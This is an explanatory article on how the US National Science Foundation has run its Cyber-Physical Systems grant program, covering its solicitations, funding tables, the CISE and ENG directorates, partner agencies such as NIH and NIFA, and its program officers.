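# How the US National Science Foundation runs its Cyber-Physical Systems program: directorates, program officers and partner agencies

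## What the Cyber-Physical Systems program is and how NSF awards a grant

The Cyber-Physical Systems program is a grant program of the US National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that supports research in most fields of science and engineering. NSF pays universities and nonprofit organizations to do the research rather than running its own laboratories. When it opened the program in 2008, it supplied about a quarter of federal support for basic research at American academic institutions. Until July 2025 the program had its own calls for proposals, known as solicitations, which NSF numbers by fiscal year and order of issue. All fourteen were titled *Cyber-Physical Systems (CPS)*, so they can be distinguished only by number. The first was NSF 08-611 and the last was NSF 24-581. The program is now one of eleven in a larger call from NSF's computing directorate.

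A cyber-physical system, or CPS, is an engineered system in which computation and physical components depend on each other. In a car that brakes by itself to avoid a collision, for example, a sensor measures the distance to the car ahead, and software commands the brakes if the gap is closing too fast. The car slows, the gap changes, and the sensor measures it again. Engineers have to evaluate the software and the car together, because the right moment to brake depends on how quickly the car can stop, and the car's motion depends on the software's command. *Cyber-Physical System Foundations and Connected Communities*, a 2025 set of NSF slides for applicants by Dubey, Sokolsky and Wachter, describes such feedback loops as a key aspect of the field. NSF 19-553 applies the term to systems of widely different sizes, including aircraft, the power grid, medical devices and micro-scale robots.

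### Two kinds of mathematics

In 2008 NSF traced much of the difficulty of building cyber-physical systems to the separate methods that computer scientists and engineers used to develop the two halves of a system. Computer scientists use discrete mathematics to reason about software, which changes state in separate steps, while engineers use differential equations to describe quantities that change continuously, such as speed, distance and temperature.

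In the braking car, even if a programmer proves that the software always commands the brakes once the gap falls below a set distance, the car could still hit the one in front. At 30 meters per second, it travels six meters during a delay of a fifth of a second between measurement and command. A proof about the order of the program's steps can leave out that delay, which an engineer must include to calculate the stopping distance.

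Without a common theory, NSF argued, designers left wide safety margins to keep components from interfering with each other. Where price or performance ruled that out, they could not easily tell how a design decision would affect the whole system, so they relied on testing, which was becoming intractable as systems grew more complex. NSF also said that certifying current systems took more than half of their total cost. It gave no source for that figure and was partly promoting its own program, but the mismatch of methods is a problem whatever certification costs. Four years later, in NSF 12-520, NSF gave the more familiar example of an electric grid in which minor events escalate into widespread blackouts that existing analysis tools could not adequately predict.

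NSF's proposed remedy was general theory, with principles that would apply across applications, and it promised to favor research that combined engineering and computer science. That aim still limits what the program funds. In 2024 NSF excluded proposals that would improve a robot without contributing anything beyond robotics, and it directed work mainly about networking or computer systems to other programs. Dubey and colleagues advise applicants to explain how the cyber and physical parts of their system depend on each other, and to show that they are offering more than a new AI model.

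Machine learning later complicated verification, which traditionally means showing that a fixed design meets its specification, because a system that keeps learning does not stay fixed. In NSF 18-538, and again a year later in NSF 19-553, NSF asked applicants what verification means for autonomous systems that learn from experience, and how to reconcile models learned from data with formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving things about a design. In NSF 20-563 it added machine learning, including real-time learning for control, to the program's core research areas. AI is one of several interests listed on the current program page, NSF's *Cyber-Physical System Foundations and Connected Communities (CPS)*. The list includes safe learning, AI-enabled autonomy and the assurance of systems that integrate AI, along with real-time scheduling, the joint design of hardware and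 software, and quantum algorithms.

### How the program began

In August 2007 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a group of experts who advise the White House, published a report on federal computing research called *Leadership Under Challenge*. NSF's founding solicitation described the new program as in line with the report's recommendations. The program was led jointly by the computing and engineering directorates, two of the large units that run NSF's research programs. They expected to put about $30 million into up to 40 awards in the first competition, and $20 million to $30 million into each later one. Proposals for the first competition were due on February 27, 2009.

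Applicants could propose work on foundations (theories and models), on methods and tools such as programming languages, or on components and whole systems. NSF also wanted to build a research community. It offered one award of up to $200,000 a year for a "virtual organization", a hub through which researchers would share results and meet people from industry. It also required every funded project to send representatives to an annual meeting, and still did in 2024. The president's council returned to the subject in its December 2010 report, *Designing a Digital Future*, where it called for continued investment. NSF cited that report in its solicitations from 2012 through NSF 17-529.

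### Project classes and expected funding

NSF sorted projects into classes and changed the classes several times. It began with Small, Medium and Large, and kept all three in NSF 10-515. In NSF 11-516 it dropped the Small class and asked for at least two lead researchers on a Medium project. A year later it replaced the remaining classes with Breakthrough, Synergy and Frontiers, which it meant to distinguish more by the kind of research goal than by budget. A Breakthrough project had to offer an advance that could change the field, and a Synergy project had to join several disciplines. The budget ranges for Synergy and Frontiers overlapped at first, but NSF removed the overlap in NSF 13-502 and kept the new ranges in NSF 14-542, NSF 15-541 and NSF 16-549.

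In 2017 NSF replaced the Breakthrough and Synergy categories with Small and Medium, which it said had a similar intent. From solicitation NSF 21-551 onward, applicants could submit Small and Medium proposals at any time of year, while Frontier proposals kept a fixed submission date.

| Solicitation | Fiscal year | Project classes and largest total budget | Expected awards | Expected funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
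| NSF 08-611 | 2009 | Small $0.6M, Medium $1.5M, Large $5M | 30–40 | $30M |
| NSF 10-515 | 2010 | Small $0.6M, Medium $1.5M, Large $5M | 30–40 | $30M |
| NSF 11-516 | 2011 | Medium $2M, Large $5M | 20–30 | $30M |
| NSF 12-520 | 2012 | Breakthrough $0.75M, Synergy $2M, Frontiers $10M | 20–30 | $31.5M |
| NSF 13-502 | 2013 | Breakthrough $0.5M, Synergy $1M, Frontiers $7M | 20–32 | $32M |
| NSF 14-542 | 2014 | Breakthrough $0.5M, Synergy $1M, Frontier $7M | 20–32 | $35M |
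| NSF 15-541 | 2015 | Breakthrough $0.5M, Synergy $1M, Frontier $7M | 20–32 | $34M |
| NSF 16-549 | 2016 | Breakthrough $0.5M, Synergy $1M, Frontier $7M | 20–32 | $34M |
| NSF 17-529 | 2017 | Small $0.5M, Medium $1M, Frontier $7M | 20–32 | $31.5M |
| NSF 18-538 | 2018 | Small $0.5M, Medium $1M, Frontier $7M | 20–32 | $29.5M |
| NSF 19-553 | 2019 | Small $0.5M, Medium $1.2M, Frontier $7M | 35–45 | $51.5M |
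| NSF 20-563 | 2020 | Medium $1.2M, Frontier $7M | 10–15 | $17M |
| NSF 21-551 | 2021 | Small $0.5M, Medium $1.2M, Frontier $7M | 20–30 | $32.4M |
| NSF 24-581 | 2024 | Small $0.6M, Medium $1.2M, Frontier $7M | 20–31 | $30.07M |

NSF set yearly limits for 2009 to 2011, so the totals here are those limits multiplied by the maximum project length. The years 2022 and 2023 have no row because NSF 21-551 remained in force.

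Expected funding stayed close to $30 million for most of the program's life, so its buying power fell as prices rose. It jumped in 2019 and dropped in 2020, but the two years averaged about $34 million, near the usual level, so the changes may be largely a matter of timing. NSF took no Small proposals in 2020 and told applicants it expected to accept them without a deadline from October of that year.

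These figures are forecasts that depended on NSF's budget and on it receiving enough good proposals. The forecasts in the fourteen solicitations add up to only about $448 million and at most 453 awards. Dubey and colleagues put the program's actual total at about $856 million over 1,424 awards from 2009 to 2025, or roughly $600,000 per award. Part of the gap comes from the years without a new solicitation, and part probably comes from joint projects, in which each university can file its own proposal and receive its own award. Since 2013 the program has also accepted proposals under CAREER, NSF's grant scheme for early-career faculty. Dubey and colleagues give no breakdown, so how much each of these contributed is unknown.

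The classes ended in 2025. Applicants may now request up to $1 million over up to four years for any type of project. The program is now part of a larger NSF call, *Future Computing Research (Future CoRe)*. The call's expected $280 million and 400 to 600 awards cover all eleven of its programs, so these totals are not comparable with figures for the Cyber-Physical Systems program alone.

### From proposal to award

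NSF's directorates each cover a broad area of research. Until the reorganization that NSF announced in December 2025, each directorate contained divisions. In *NSF initiates more layoffs amid major agency shake-up*, Harvey (2025) reported 37 divisions across eight directorates. Programs, each with its own scope and staff, sat below the divisions. Program officers, many of whom have the title "program director", are the scientists and engineers who organize the review of proposals and recommend which to fund. In the computing directorate, the officers who led the CPS program worked in the Division of Computer and Network Systems, though other divisions also took part.

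Under that structure, the path from proposal to grant hardly changed, and NSF described it in nearly the same words in 2008 and 2024. A university or nonprofit organization submits the proposal for its researchers, and NSF first checks that it follows the rules. NSF returns some proposals without review, including any that would put one person on more than two CPS proposals within twelve months.

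A program officer then chooses the reviewers, usually three to ten experts from outside NSF. Applicants may suggest people to include or avoid, but the officer may disregard the suggestions. For the CPS program, NSF assembled several panels, organized by the topics of the proposals it received, and added individual reviewers where needed. Staff from partner agencies worked with NSF staff on the panels.

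Reviewers judge every NSF proposal on its intellectual merit, meaning its potential to advance knowledge, and on its broader impacts, meaning its potential benefit to society. The CPS program also asked reviewers to consider how well a proposal integrated the cyber and physical sides of its subject in 2008, and the team's plan for managing the project and working together in 2024. Each reviewer writes an assessment, gives a rating and recommends that NSF support or decline the proposal.

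The program officer is not bound by this advice, but weighs it along with other factors and sends a recommendation to the division director. The director's decision completes the scientific review. NSF tries to reach that decision within six months of the deadline or the date it receives the proposal, whichever is later.

The proposal then goes to the Division of Grants and Agreements, which examines its business and financial side. Only a grants and agreements officer can commit NSF's money, and NSF warns that researchers who spend money or hire staff based on a conversation with a program officer do so at their own risk. All applicants receive their reviews without the reviewers' names. Grant holders report their progress to the program officer each year, and a late report delays any further installments.

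The program officer took part in nearly every stage, from choosing the reviewers to reading the annual reports, while the division director and the grants officer each had to approve an award near the end of the process. The reorganization replaced the divisions with sections, and NSF (2026) told computing researchers in a letter that program officers would also have more discretion over how many reviews a proposal needs.

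## How the computing and engineering directorates have shared the program

NSF set up the Cyber-Physical Systems program under two directorates, Computer and Information Science and Engineering (CISE) and Engineering (ENG). Both were still running it when NSF issued the program's last separate solicitation in 2024. Since July 2025, CISE has administered the program, and ENG has been one of four directorates that NSF calls "interdisciplinary collaborators".

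### The NSF units named on each solicitation

At the top of its 2008 solicitation, and of NSF 10-515 and NSF 11-516, NSF named only the two directorates, CISE and ENG. In 2012 it began to name divisions as well. Three were in CISE: Computer and Network Systems (CNS); Computing and Communication Foundations (CCF), which covered subjects such as algorithms and the design of software and hardware; and Information and Intelligent Systems (IIS), which covered artificial intelligence, data and the ways people use computers. The two ENG divisions were Electrical, Communications and Cyber Systems (ECCS), whose subjects included control and power grids, and Civil, Mechanical and Manufacturing Innovation (CMMI).

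| Solicitation | Fiscal year | CISE units | ENG units | Units of other directorates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF 08-611 | 2009 | Directorate only | Directorate only | None |
| NSF 10-515 | 2010 | Directorate only | Directorate only | None |
| NSF 11-516 | 2011 | Directorate only | Directorate only | None |
| NSF 12-520 | 2012 | CNS, CCF, IIS | ECCS, CMMI | None |
| NSF 13-502 | 2013 | CNS, CCF, IIS | ECCS, CMMI | None |
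| NSF 14-542 | 2014 | CNS, CCF, IIS, Advanced Cyberinfrastructure | ECCS, CMMI, CBET | None |
| NSF 19-553 | 2019 | CNS, CCF, IIS, Advanced Cyberinfrastructure | ECCS, CMMI | One for education, two for social science |
| NSF 21-551 | 2021 | CNS, CCF, IIS, Advanced Cyberinfrastructure | ECCS, CMMI | None |
| NSF 24-581 | 2024 | CNS, CCF, IIS | ECCS, CMMI | None |

The same five divisions are in every row from 2012 onward, and the others are in only some of them. In 2014 NSF added Advanced Cyberinfrastructure, the CISE unit for the supercomputers, data systems and networks that researchers use. It also added a third ENG division, Chemical, Bioengineering, Environmental, and Transport Systems (CBET). The officer who represented CBET that year was still listed as a contact in NSF's *2015 Cyber-Physical Systems Solicitation*, but the division was not on the 2019 list.

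The broadest list in the table is from 2019, when NSF named a unit of its education directorate that studies how people learn, along with the Division of Behavioral and Cognitive Sciences and the Division of Social and Economic Sciences. The table has no rows for 2015 to 2018, so these units may have joined before 2019. That seems likely, because NSF called its revisions to the 2018 solicitation minimal and mentioned no new units among them. All three were off the list by 2021, but the table has no row for 2020.

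NSF said little about such departures. In the revision notes for its 2024 solicitation, it told applicants that the National Institutes of Health had withdrawn but did not mention that the cyberinfrastructure office was also no longer listed.

### One call and one review

NSF's *Cyber-Physical Systems (CPS) Solicitation Frequently Asked Questions*, written for the first competition, gives the clearest account of how the two directorates worked together. A team whose project spanned computing and engineering submitted one proposal instead of applying to each directorate separately. The proposal then went to a panel with reviewers from computer science, engineering and the field in which the team planned to apply its results. The lead researcher did not have to be a computer scientist, because NSF cared about the team's expertise, not its members' departments. Researchers with a purely traditional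 topic in either field had to apply to the directorates' existing core programs.

NSF treated the program as agency-wide, so proposals to it did not count toward CISE's limits. CISE allowed each computer scientist two proposals a year to its core programs and another two to its own cross-cutting programs. A researcher could submit two CPS proposals in addition to these.

Each directorate supplied program officers. In 2008 NSF listed one point of contact from CISE and one from ENG. That November Branicky, Gill and Midkiff (2008), in *Cyber-Physical Systems Initiative*, presented the new program together at a transportation workshop. Two of them worked in CNS and the third in ECCS. NSF later listed many more contacts:

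| Fiscal year | CISE officers | ENG officers | Other NSF officers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2012 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 2014 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| 2019 | 8 | 7 | 2 |
| 2021 | 9 | 5 | 0 |
| 2024 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The 2024 count for CISE includes two officers whom NSF listed without a division but had placed in CISE in earlier years. NSF did not say how much time the officers spent on the program, so the numbers are only a loose measure of each directorate's effort. They do show that ENG's part was more than nominal and no smaller at the end than in the early years.

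The order of the names is a better guide to who led. In 2015 and 2019, a CNS officer came first and an ECCS officer second, followed by all the other NSF officers in alphabetical order. A CNS officer also headed the lists in 2014 and 2021. CNS therefore seems to have been the program's lead division, with ECCS as its main counterpart in engineering.

### Who paid

NSF told applicants to the first competition that CISE and ENG were funding the program jointly, but it did not give their shares. In later solicitations, it published one expected total for each competition, again without dividing it between the directorates. If NSF has published a split, it is most likely in the agency's annual budget requests to Congress.

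Federal assistance numbers in the solicitations give one indication of which directorates were paying. Federal agencies attach these numbers to their grant programs, and NSF's research directorates each have their own. In 2008 NSF listed the numbers for ENG (47.041) and CISE (47.070). In 2019 it added the numbers for social science and education, which fits the longer list of units that year. By 2021 NSF had returned to the original two, and it kept both in 2024. The numbers identify the directorates whose programs could make awards under a solicitation, but they don't show how many projects each directorate paid for.

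### The move into Future Computing Research

On July 25, 2025, NSF replaced the program's solicitation with NSF 25-543, a CISE call named Future Computing Research, or Future CoRe (NSF, 2025). The new call also replaced NSF 24-589, for CISE's core programs, and NSF 25-527, for the Smart and Connected Communities program.

Smart and Connected Communities combined technology with social science to work on local problems such as transportation, public safety and disaster recovery. Dubey and colleagues put its total at about $302 million over 560 awards from 2016 to 2025, a little more than a third of their figure for the CPS program. They also wrote that NSF had launched Smart and Connected Communities to integrate social and technical research from the CPS community, so the two programs were already related when NSF merged them. The merged program is called Cyber-Physical System Foundations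 and Connected Communities but kept the abbreviation CPS.

NSF divided the merged program into two tracks, and applicants have to put the abbreviation for one of them in the title of their proposal:

- **Foundational research (CPS-FR)** covers theories, methods and tools. Dubey and colleagues told applicants that the results should be reusable, and that a proposal should not be framed only as an application in one field.
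- **Community-inspired research (CPS-CIR)** starts from the needs of a community that the applicants define. Members of the community have to help shape the research questions, and the team has to measure whether the work benefits them. The community can be a group with a common interest instead of a place.

A team studying flood-warning networks could submit a proposal to either track. For the foundational track, it might develop a method for controlling any sensor network when some readings are unreliable. For the community track, it might work with a town's emergency managers to decide what the network should detect, then measure whether residents received warnings in time. Both tracks require fundamental research, so a team could not use the community track just to install existing equipment.

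The new $1 million cap excluded the largest projects. A Frontier project could receive $7 million over five years, or $1.4 million a year, whereas NSF now discourages requests for more than $300,000 in any one year. It expects a typical project to cost $150,000 to $250,000 a year, close to the 2024 maximum of $200,000 a year for a Small project. The cap applies to all eleven programs in the call, so NSF was probably simplifying its rules rather than judging large CPS projects.

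Applicants also lost the separate allowance for CPS proposals that they had in 2008. NSF now accepts at most two proposals per person in any twelve months across all eleven programs, so a computer scientist who submits two on algorithms cannot also submit one on cyber-physical systems. The rules on content became lighter. Dubey and colleagues said that NSF would not enforce any requirement from the old CPS and Smart and Connected Communities solicitations. In 2024 those requirements had included a section on the project's CPS research focus, an evaluation plan and a plan for managing the collaboration. Dubey and colleagues still advised applicants to cover much of the same material, because reviewers would look for it.

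A proposal can now be relevant to several of the eleven programs. Applicants begin the title with the abbreviation for the closest program, followed by those for the others, and CISE officers consider reviewing the proposal together. CISE and ENG used to share the review of CPS proposals in a similar way, but the current arrangement is among programs within one directorate.

All CPS proposals now go through CISE. NSF's program page lists the directorates for engineering, geosciences, STEM education, and social, behavioral and economic sciences as collaborators, but doesn't describe what each contributes. CISE has more partners inside NSF than in 2024, when ENG was the only one, but ENG's position is weaker. The call, NSF 25-543, has only the CISE assistance number. So does its entry on the federal grants website, *Computer and Information Science and Engineering (CISE)*, which NSF updated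 in May 2026. The awards therefore probably come from CISE's budget, although ENG may still contribute to individual projects.

### The end of NSF's divisions

The CPS team was probably still in CNS when NSF published the new call. The team shared a telephone number with the division's computer systems and networking programs, and CNS officers had used that number in earlier solicitations.

Soon afterward, CISE replaced its divisions, including CNS, with six thematic sections as part of a restructuring that NSF announced on December 15, 2025. According to NSF's letter to researchers, one section is named Cyber, Physical and Intelligent Systems, and four others cover the foundations of computing and AI, software and systems, human-centered computing and education, and large centers and testbeds. The sixth, the Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure, kept its old name.

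NSF told researchers they would find familiar programs "in their logical location", but the letter did not specify where each program was going. For the CPS program, the logical location is the section with the most similar name. The section's page, *Cyber, Physical and Intelligent Systems*, includes cyber-physical systems in its scope, along with robotics and cybersecurity. The program's own page does not confirm that the program is in this section, since it gives only the CPS team's address and telephone number.

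ENG changed much less. Don Millard, the head of the directorate, told researchers that its four divisions would become sections. In *A Message from NSF Engineering Leadership*, he listed them as CBET, CMMI, ECCS and EEC, the unit for engineering education and research centers. The two engineering divisions on every list since 2012 in the table above continued as sections, while CISE broke up the three divisions that had worked with them. Millard also announced that each section would have a broad call for proposals, open at any time.

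### The August 2026 funding notices

NSF released several of those calls on August 17, 2026, among 12 notices of funding opportunity worth more than $1.5 billion in total. None of the twelve replaced NSF 25-543, judging by their titles and summaries in NSF's *August 2026 Notices of Funding Opportunity for Foundational Research* (2026). After the notices appeared, NSF's website still listed NSF 25-543 as the latest CPS solicitation.

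The only notice from CISE was for Expeditions in Computing, a program for ambitious, long-term research. In 2008, NSF let teams with large projects decide whether Expeditions or the CPS program was the better fit. Expeditions may again suit some teams whose plans exceed the $1 million limit, though they would have to compete with projects from all of computing.

ENG issued separate notices for ECCS, CMMI and CBET. The University of Kentucky told its researchers that several of the August notices updated core programs to match the reorganization. In the process, ECCS dropped "Cyber" from its name and became Electrical, Communications and Computing Systems. Engineers who work on cyber-physical systems can still seek support in both directorates, but they now have to choose between an ENG call and a CISE call instead of applying to a joint solicitation.

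NSF's general policy now makes a return to that arrangement less likely. In September 2026, Brian Stone, who was performing the duties of NSF's director, wrote in *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science* that NSF was consolidating its funding opportunities, and that those for discovery research would advance understanding "within a given directorate's disciplines" (Stone, 2026). He also promised support for ambitious multidisciplinary work, so CISE and ENG may continue to cooperate on individual projects. But a program that two directorates run and pay for together would be harder to fit into calls organized by directorate.

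## How partner agencies join the program, choose proposals and pay for them

In 2014 NSF opened the Cyber-Physical Systems competition to other federal agencies, which could choose proposals from it and pay for them. NSF hoped to find research needs shared by several fields and to get results into use sooner. The agencies gained access to ideas they might not otherwise see. In NSF 18-538, NSF told applicants that the partners wanted creative projects that researchers would not typically send to the agencies' own calls.

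### Which agencies took part, and when

In 2012, NSF promised to announce joint opportunities in Dear Colleague Letters, the public letters it uses for news outside a solicitation, but it didn't name any partners. The promise appears in CPS-VO's *NSF Announces Updated CPS Solicitation*, a notice on the website of the program's virtual organization, and NSF repeated it in NSF 13-502. The first named partners joined with NSF 14-542, which NSF posted on March 5, 2014.

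| Partner | Joined | Later record |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Homeland Security, Science and Technology Directorate | 2014 | Still a sponsor in early 2021, but not among the collaborations NSF listed in August 2025 |
| Federal Highway Administration | 2014 | Still collaborating in August 2025 |
| Department of Transportation, Intelligent Transportation Systems Joint Program Office | 2014, through the Highway Administration | Last named in 2017 |
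| NASA, Aeronautics Research Mission Directorate | 2015 | Last named in 2017 |
| National Institutes of Health (NIH): National Institute of Biomedical Imaging and Bioengineering, National Cancer Institute, National Center for Advancing Translational Sciences | 2015 | Withdrew by the 2024 solicitation |
| NIH: Office of Behavioral and Social Sciences Research | 2015 | Last named in 2017 |
| Department of Agriculture, National Institute of Food and Agriculture (NIFA) | 2016 | Still collaborating in August 2025 |
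| German Research Foundation | 2019 | Not among the collaborations NSF listed in August 2025 |

NASA took part in three competitions, from 2015 to 2017. In 2018 NSF dropped NASA, the transportation department's joint program office and NIH's behavioral research office from the solicitation. That year's revision notes listed seven other changes but not these departures. The same solicitation added aeronautics to the program's application areas, so NASA's departure was probably not due to NSF losing interest in aviation.

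The behavioral research office may never have put its own money into the program. In 2015 NSF gave federal assistance numbers and mission statements for the other three NIH units but not for this one. By 2017 NSF had removed the office from the top of the solicitation, although the text still mentioned it.

The remaining federal partners stayed the same for several years. The University of Akron's *Cyber-Physical Systems*, a notice about the 2020 competition, lists the same agencies and NIH units as the 2018 solicitation. The same four agencies were still sponsors in February 2021, according to Route Fifty's *NSF pushing for agency-specific cyber-physical research* (2021).

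In 2019, NSF added the German Research Foundation, Germany's main public funder of university research. It was the program's only foreign partner. In international partnerships like this, each funder usually pays for the researchers in its own country.

NIH is the only partner whose exit NSF is known to have announced. In the 2024 solicitation, NSF also limited the medical proposals it would accept. The two changes were probably connected, because without NIH the program no longer had a partner whose mission was health.

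### What the agencies wanted

**Homeland Security** wanted to protect critical systems from attacks and faults. In 2014 NSF described the department's main areas of interest as transportation, emergency response, energy and healthcare. The department also wanted faster ways to verify and certify systems without losing confidence in their safety. By 2018 its priorities were cars and heavy vehicles, emergency response and building automation, and it had added protecting personal privacy. Route Fifty reported that in 2021 the department was interested in defending industrial controls from cyberattacks.

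**The Federal Highway Administration** first sought research on connected vehicles, which exchange data with each other and with road infrastructure. It wanted ways to test them at large scale, including simulations linked to real equipment. A particular difficulty was that new technology might have to work for 30 years or more alongside whatever was already on the road. The average private car was more than ten years old, and traffic signals lasted even longer. In 2016 the agency broadened its request to include public needs such as getting people of any ability to and from a transit stop. The joint program office focused on combining connected vehicles with automated driving.

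**NASA's aeronautics directorate** wanted autonomous systems that people could justifiably trust. One of its examples was flying drones safely in the same airspace as other aircraft, which requires reliable communication, collision avoidance and separation. It also asked what "trust" in such a system consists of and how designers could measure it. In 2016 it added "smart airports", where systems on the ground would share data with air traffic management.

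**NIH** asked for medical systems that sense and respond, such as artificial organs, along with devices that work together and technology that reduces errors in intensive care. It was also interested in homes that could support people with disabilities and in monitoring laboratory models of cancer in real time.

In 2016, **NIFA** gave strong preference to two topics, listed in NSF 16-549. One was connected communities, including indoor farms in cities and better digital services in rural areas. The other was using farm data to control operations in real time. Farmers often used measurements of soil, weather or markets only when and where they collected them, and NIFA wanted those data to guide decisions elsewhere in the food supply chain. NIFA noted that "real time" can be slower in agriculture than in other fields, which leaves more time to process large datasets.

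All of these agencies had practical problems to solve, while the program paid for research with general application. NSF therefore asked for basic research that met an agency's needs and could be put to use quickly. When the first partners joined, NSF introduced a "transition to practice" option, with extra money for turning results into something an organization could use. Applicants could request up to $167,000 more for a Breakthrough project, $400,000 more for a Synergy project or $1 million more for a Frontier project. The option was open to all applicants, but NSF particularly encouraged it in areas that mattered to the partners.

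### One review with several possible funders

By 2015, most of the partner agencies had joined the program. Under that year's solicitation, NSF 15-541, applicants sent their proposals to NSF, which ran a single review for all of them and assigned partner staff to panels according to the type of funding requested.

A team could request a particular funder by ending its project summary with "Requested funding agency:" and the agency's abbreviation, but only if it had already spoken to a program officer there and received permission or instructions to do so. If a proposal had no such line, all the sponsoring agencies could consider it. The agencies decided among themselves which of them would fund a successful proposal, so a team's request was not binding.

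Under the rule, the agencies could match projects to their budgets, and researchers did not have to guess the right funder. But a team might not know, when it applied, whose financial rules would govern its grant. A team also could not improve its chances by sending much the same proposal to another program at NSF or a partner agency, because NSF would return the duplicate without review.

The partners' own standards complicated the single review. NIH used a scale from 1 to 9 and did not score broader impacts, one of NSF's two main criteria. It asked reviewers to judge a project's significance, investigators, innovation, approach and research environment. When NIFA joined, it added criteria on whether the team had adequate facilities and how relevant the project was to agriculture. In 2018 NSF said its panels would apply the standard NSF criteria to every proposal, including those aimed at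 a partner.

### How each agency paid

Once the agencies agreed on a funder, the proposal followed NSF's ordinary award path if NSF was paying, or one of four other routes if it was not.

| Funder | Who made the award | What happened after selection |
|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security or Transportation | NSF | The department transferred money to NSF, which applied its usual rules |
| NASA | NASA | NSF transferred the proposal to NASA's procurement process |
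| NIH | NIH | The researcher resubmitted the proposal to NIH, where an advisory council reviewed it |
| NIFA | NIFA | NIFA made the final decision and sent the application to its awards office |

The process was simplest for researchers when a partner agency transferred its funds to NSF, because they dealt with NSF throughout. NASA's process was the hardest to predict from the solicitation, because NSF referred questions about overhead and award conditions to NASA's program officer.

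NIH added the most rules. It expected to fund only the two smaller project classes, and it limited direct costs (project expenses such as salaries and equipment) to about $100,000 a year for a Breakthrough project and $250,000 a year for a Synergy project. A four-year Synergy project with direct costs of $250,000 a year would have reached the $1 million maximum, leaving nothing for the university's overhead. With overhead at 50 percent of direct costs, the team could have requested only about $167,000 a year in direct costs.

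Companies, individuals, national laboratories and federal agencies could apply for NIFA funding, although NSF excluded them from the rest of the competition. They had to contact a NIFA program officer first and then name NIFA as the requested funder. NSF would return their proposals unread if they didn't name NIFA.

NIFA could also require a grant holder to match its award if the project was applied research on a specific farm commodity and was not national in scope. A university with a $500,000 award for such a project had to supply another $500,000 in cash, goods or services from non-federal sources. For other CPS awards, NSF prohibited applicants from volunteering a contribution.

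### A highway proposal in 2015

Suppose a university team plans a four-year, $900,000 Synergy project to test how connected cars and traffic signals would behave across a whole city. The project would link a simulation to real signals and vehicles.

The team first spoke to a program officer at the Federal Highway Administration, who agreed that the team could request the agency's support. It wrote "Requested funding agency: DOT" in the project summary and submitted the proposal to NSF between April 20 and May 4. Because the project would last more than three years, the plan had to include an experiment on an actual cyber-physical system. The team could propose using one of the Department of Transportation's test sites or the Highway Administration's laboratory in McLean, Virginia. The agency would cover its own costs at the laboratory separately.

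An NSF panel then reviewed the proposal, with transportation staff taking part. If the panel gave a favorable review and the Highway Administration wanted the project, the department transferred the money to NSF. NSF made the award under its normal conditions, and the team sent its annual reports to NSF. If the Highway Administration decided against the project, NSF or another partner could still fund it.

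### A medical proposal in 2015

A second team wanted to develop an artificial pancreas, which measures a patient's blood sugar and adjusts the insulin supply. The team requested $100,000 a year in direct costs for three years. With overhead at 50 percent, the total came to $450,000, within the $500,000 limit for a Breakthrough project.

This team got permission to name NIH and submitted its proposal to NSF by the same deadline. It had to explain how the device would meet patients' needs. If the research involved human participants, the team also had to describe the risks to them, how it would obtain their consent and whom it planned to enroll.

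If the National Institute of Biomedical Imaging and Bioengineering selected a proposal for possible funding after the NSF-run review, the team had to resubmit it in NIH's format to NIH's Center for Scientific Review. A cover letter identified the application as part of the CPS competition. The team could not raise the budget or change the science, so it could not improve the design in response to the panel's criticisms.

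NIH entered the application and the review results into its own system, and the institute's National Advisory Council considered them before the institute made its funding decision. A proposal could therefore go unfunded even if it had impressed both the panel and the institute's staff. NIH's rules governed any award the institute made, and the team could later compete for a renewal at NIH.

### NIFA's 30 percent cap

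Universities charge research grants for indirect costs, or overhead, such as buildings, utilities and administration. Each university negotiates a rate with the federal government, normally as a percentage of direct costs. Congress set a lower ceiling for NIFA awards in Section 713 of the Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2016, which limited indirect costs to 30 percent of the total federal funds in the award.

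NSF also expressed the cap as 42.857 percent of direct costs, which is equivalent to 30 percent of the total award. On a $500,000 award, the university could charge at most $150,000 for overhead, which is 42.857 percent of the remaining $350,000 in direct costs.

A university whose negotiated rate was lower than NIFA's cap had to use its own rate, so one with a rate of 40 percent would have been unaffected. At a university with a rate of 55 percent, a $500,000 award would normally have divided into about $322,600 for the project and $177,400 for overhead, assuming the rate applied to all direct costs. NIFA's cap would have moved about $27,400 of that overhead to the research.

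The cap depended on annual spending laws. In 2018 NSF told applicants that Congress might include similar language in that year's appropriation and advised them to budget within the 30 percent limit.

### How much the partners contributed

The partners' total contribution, in dollars or awards, does not appear to be public. NSF published one expected amount for each competition and did not divide it among the agencies.

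Those amounts did not clearly increase as agencies joined. The forecast rose by $3 million in 2014, when the first two agencies joined, fell by $1 million in 2015, when NASA and NIH joined, and stayed the same in 2016, when NIFA joined. The partners may have contributed little, NSF may have left their money out of the forecasts, or NSF may have counted their money and reduced its own share.

The program's total spending is hard to work out because partner agencies pay in different ways. NSF awards included money from Homeland Security and Transportation, while NASA, NIH and NIFA made their own awards. The program's reported total of about $856 million could therefore include money from the first two departments but leave out projects that the other three agencies funded. Publications are another way to find those projects, because from 2015 researchers had to credit the joint program in their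 papers and give the funding agency and award number.

### The partnerships since 2025

NSF 25-543, the computing call that replaced the separate CPS solicitation, lists no partner agencies, but Dubey and colleagues listed existing collaborations with NIFA and the Federal Highway Administration in their August 2025 slides. The program is again in a position similar to that of 2012 and 2013, when NSF was cooperating with other agencies but did not name them in the solicitation.

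The Highway Administration's method would be easier to continue on those terms than NIFA's. The Highway Administration can transfer money to NSF for a project it likes, and the researchers need no special instructions because NSF still makes the award. If NIFA still makes its own awards under its own limits on overhead, researchers would need to know those limits when they prepare their budgets.

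## Who has run the program: its program officers and their roles

Between 2008 and 2024, NSF named at least 37 of its staff as contacts for the Cyber-Physical Systems program, many of them in only one or two solicitations. The leadership changed less often. Helen Gill led the program until 2013, and David Corman was listed first from 2014 to 2024.

### Work beyond the reviews

Besides handling reviews, program officers shaped the program itself. NSF's solicitations did not name their writers, so it is hard to tell who wrote which parts. The staff biographies in CPS-VO's *2016 CPS PI Meeting* give a better idea of the job. Radhakisan Baheti, for many years the program's main engineering contact, had developed NSF initiatives on semiconductor manufacturing and intelligent control. Wendy Nilsen, a CPS contact from 2017 to 2021, led a joint NSF-NIH call for health technology research.

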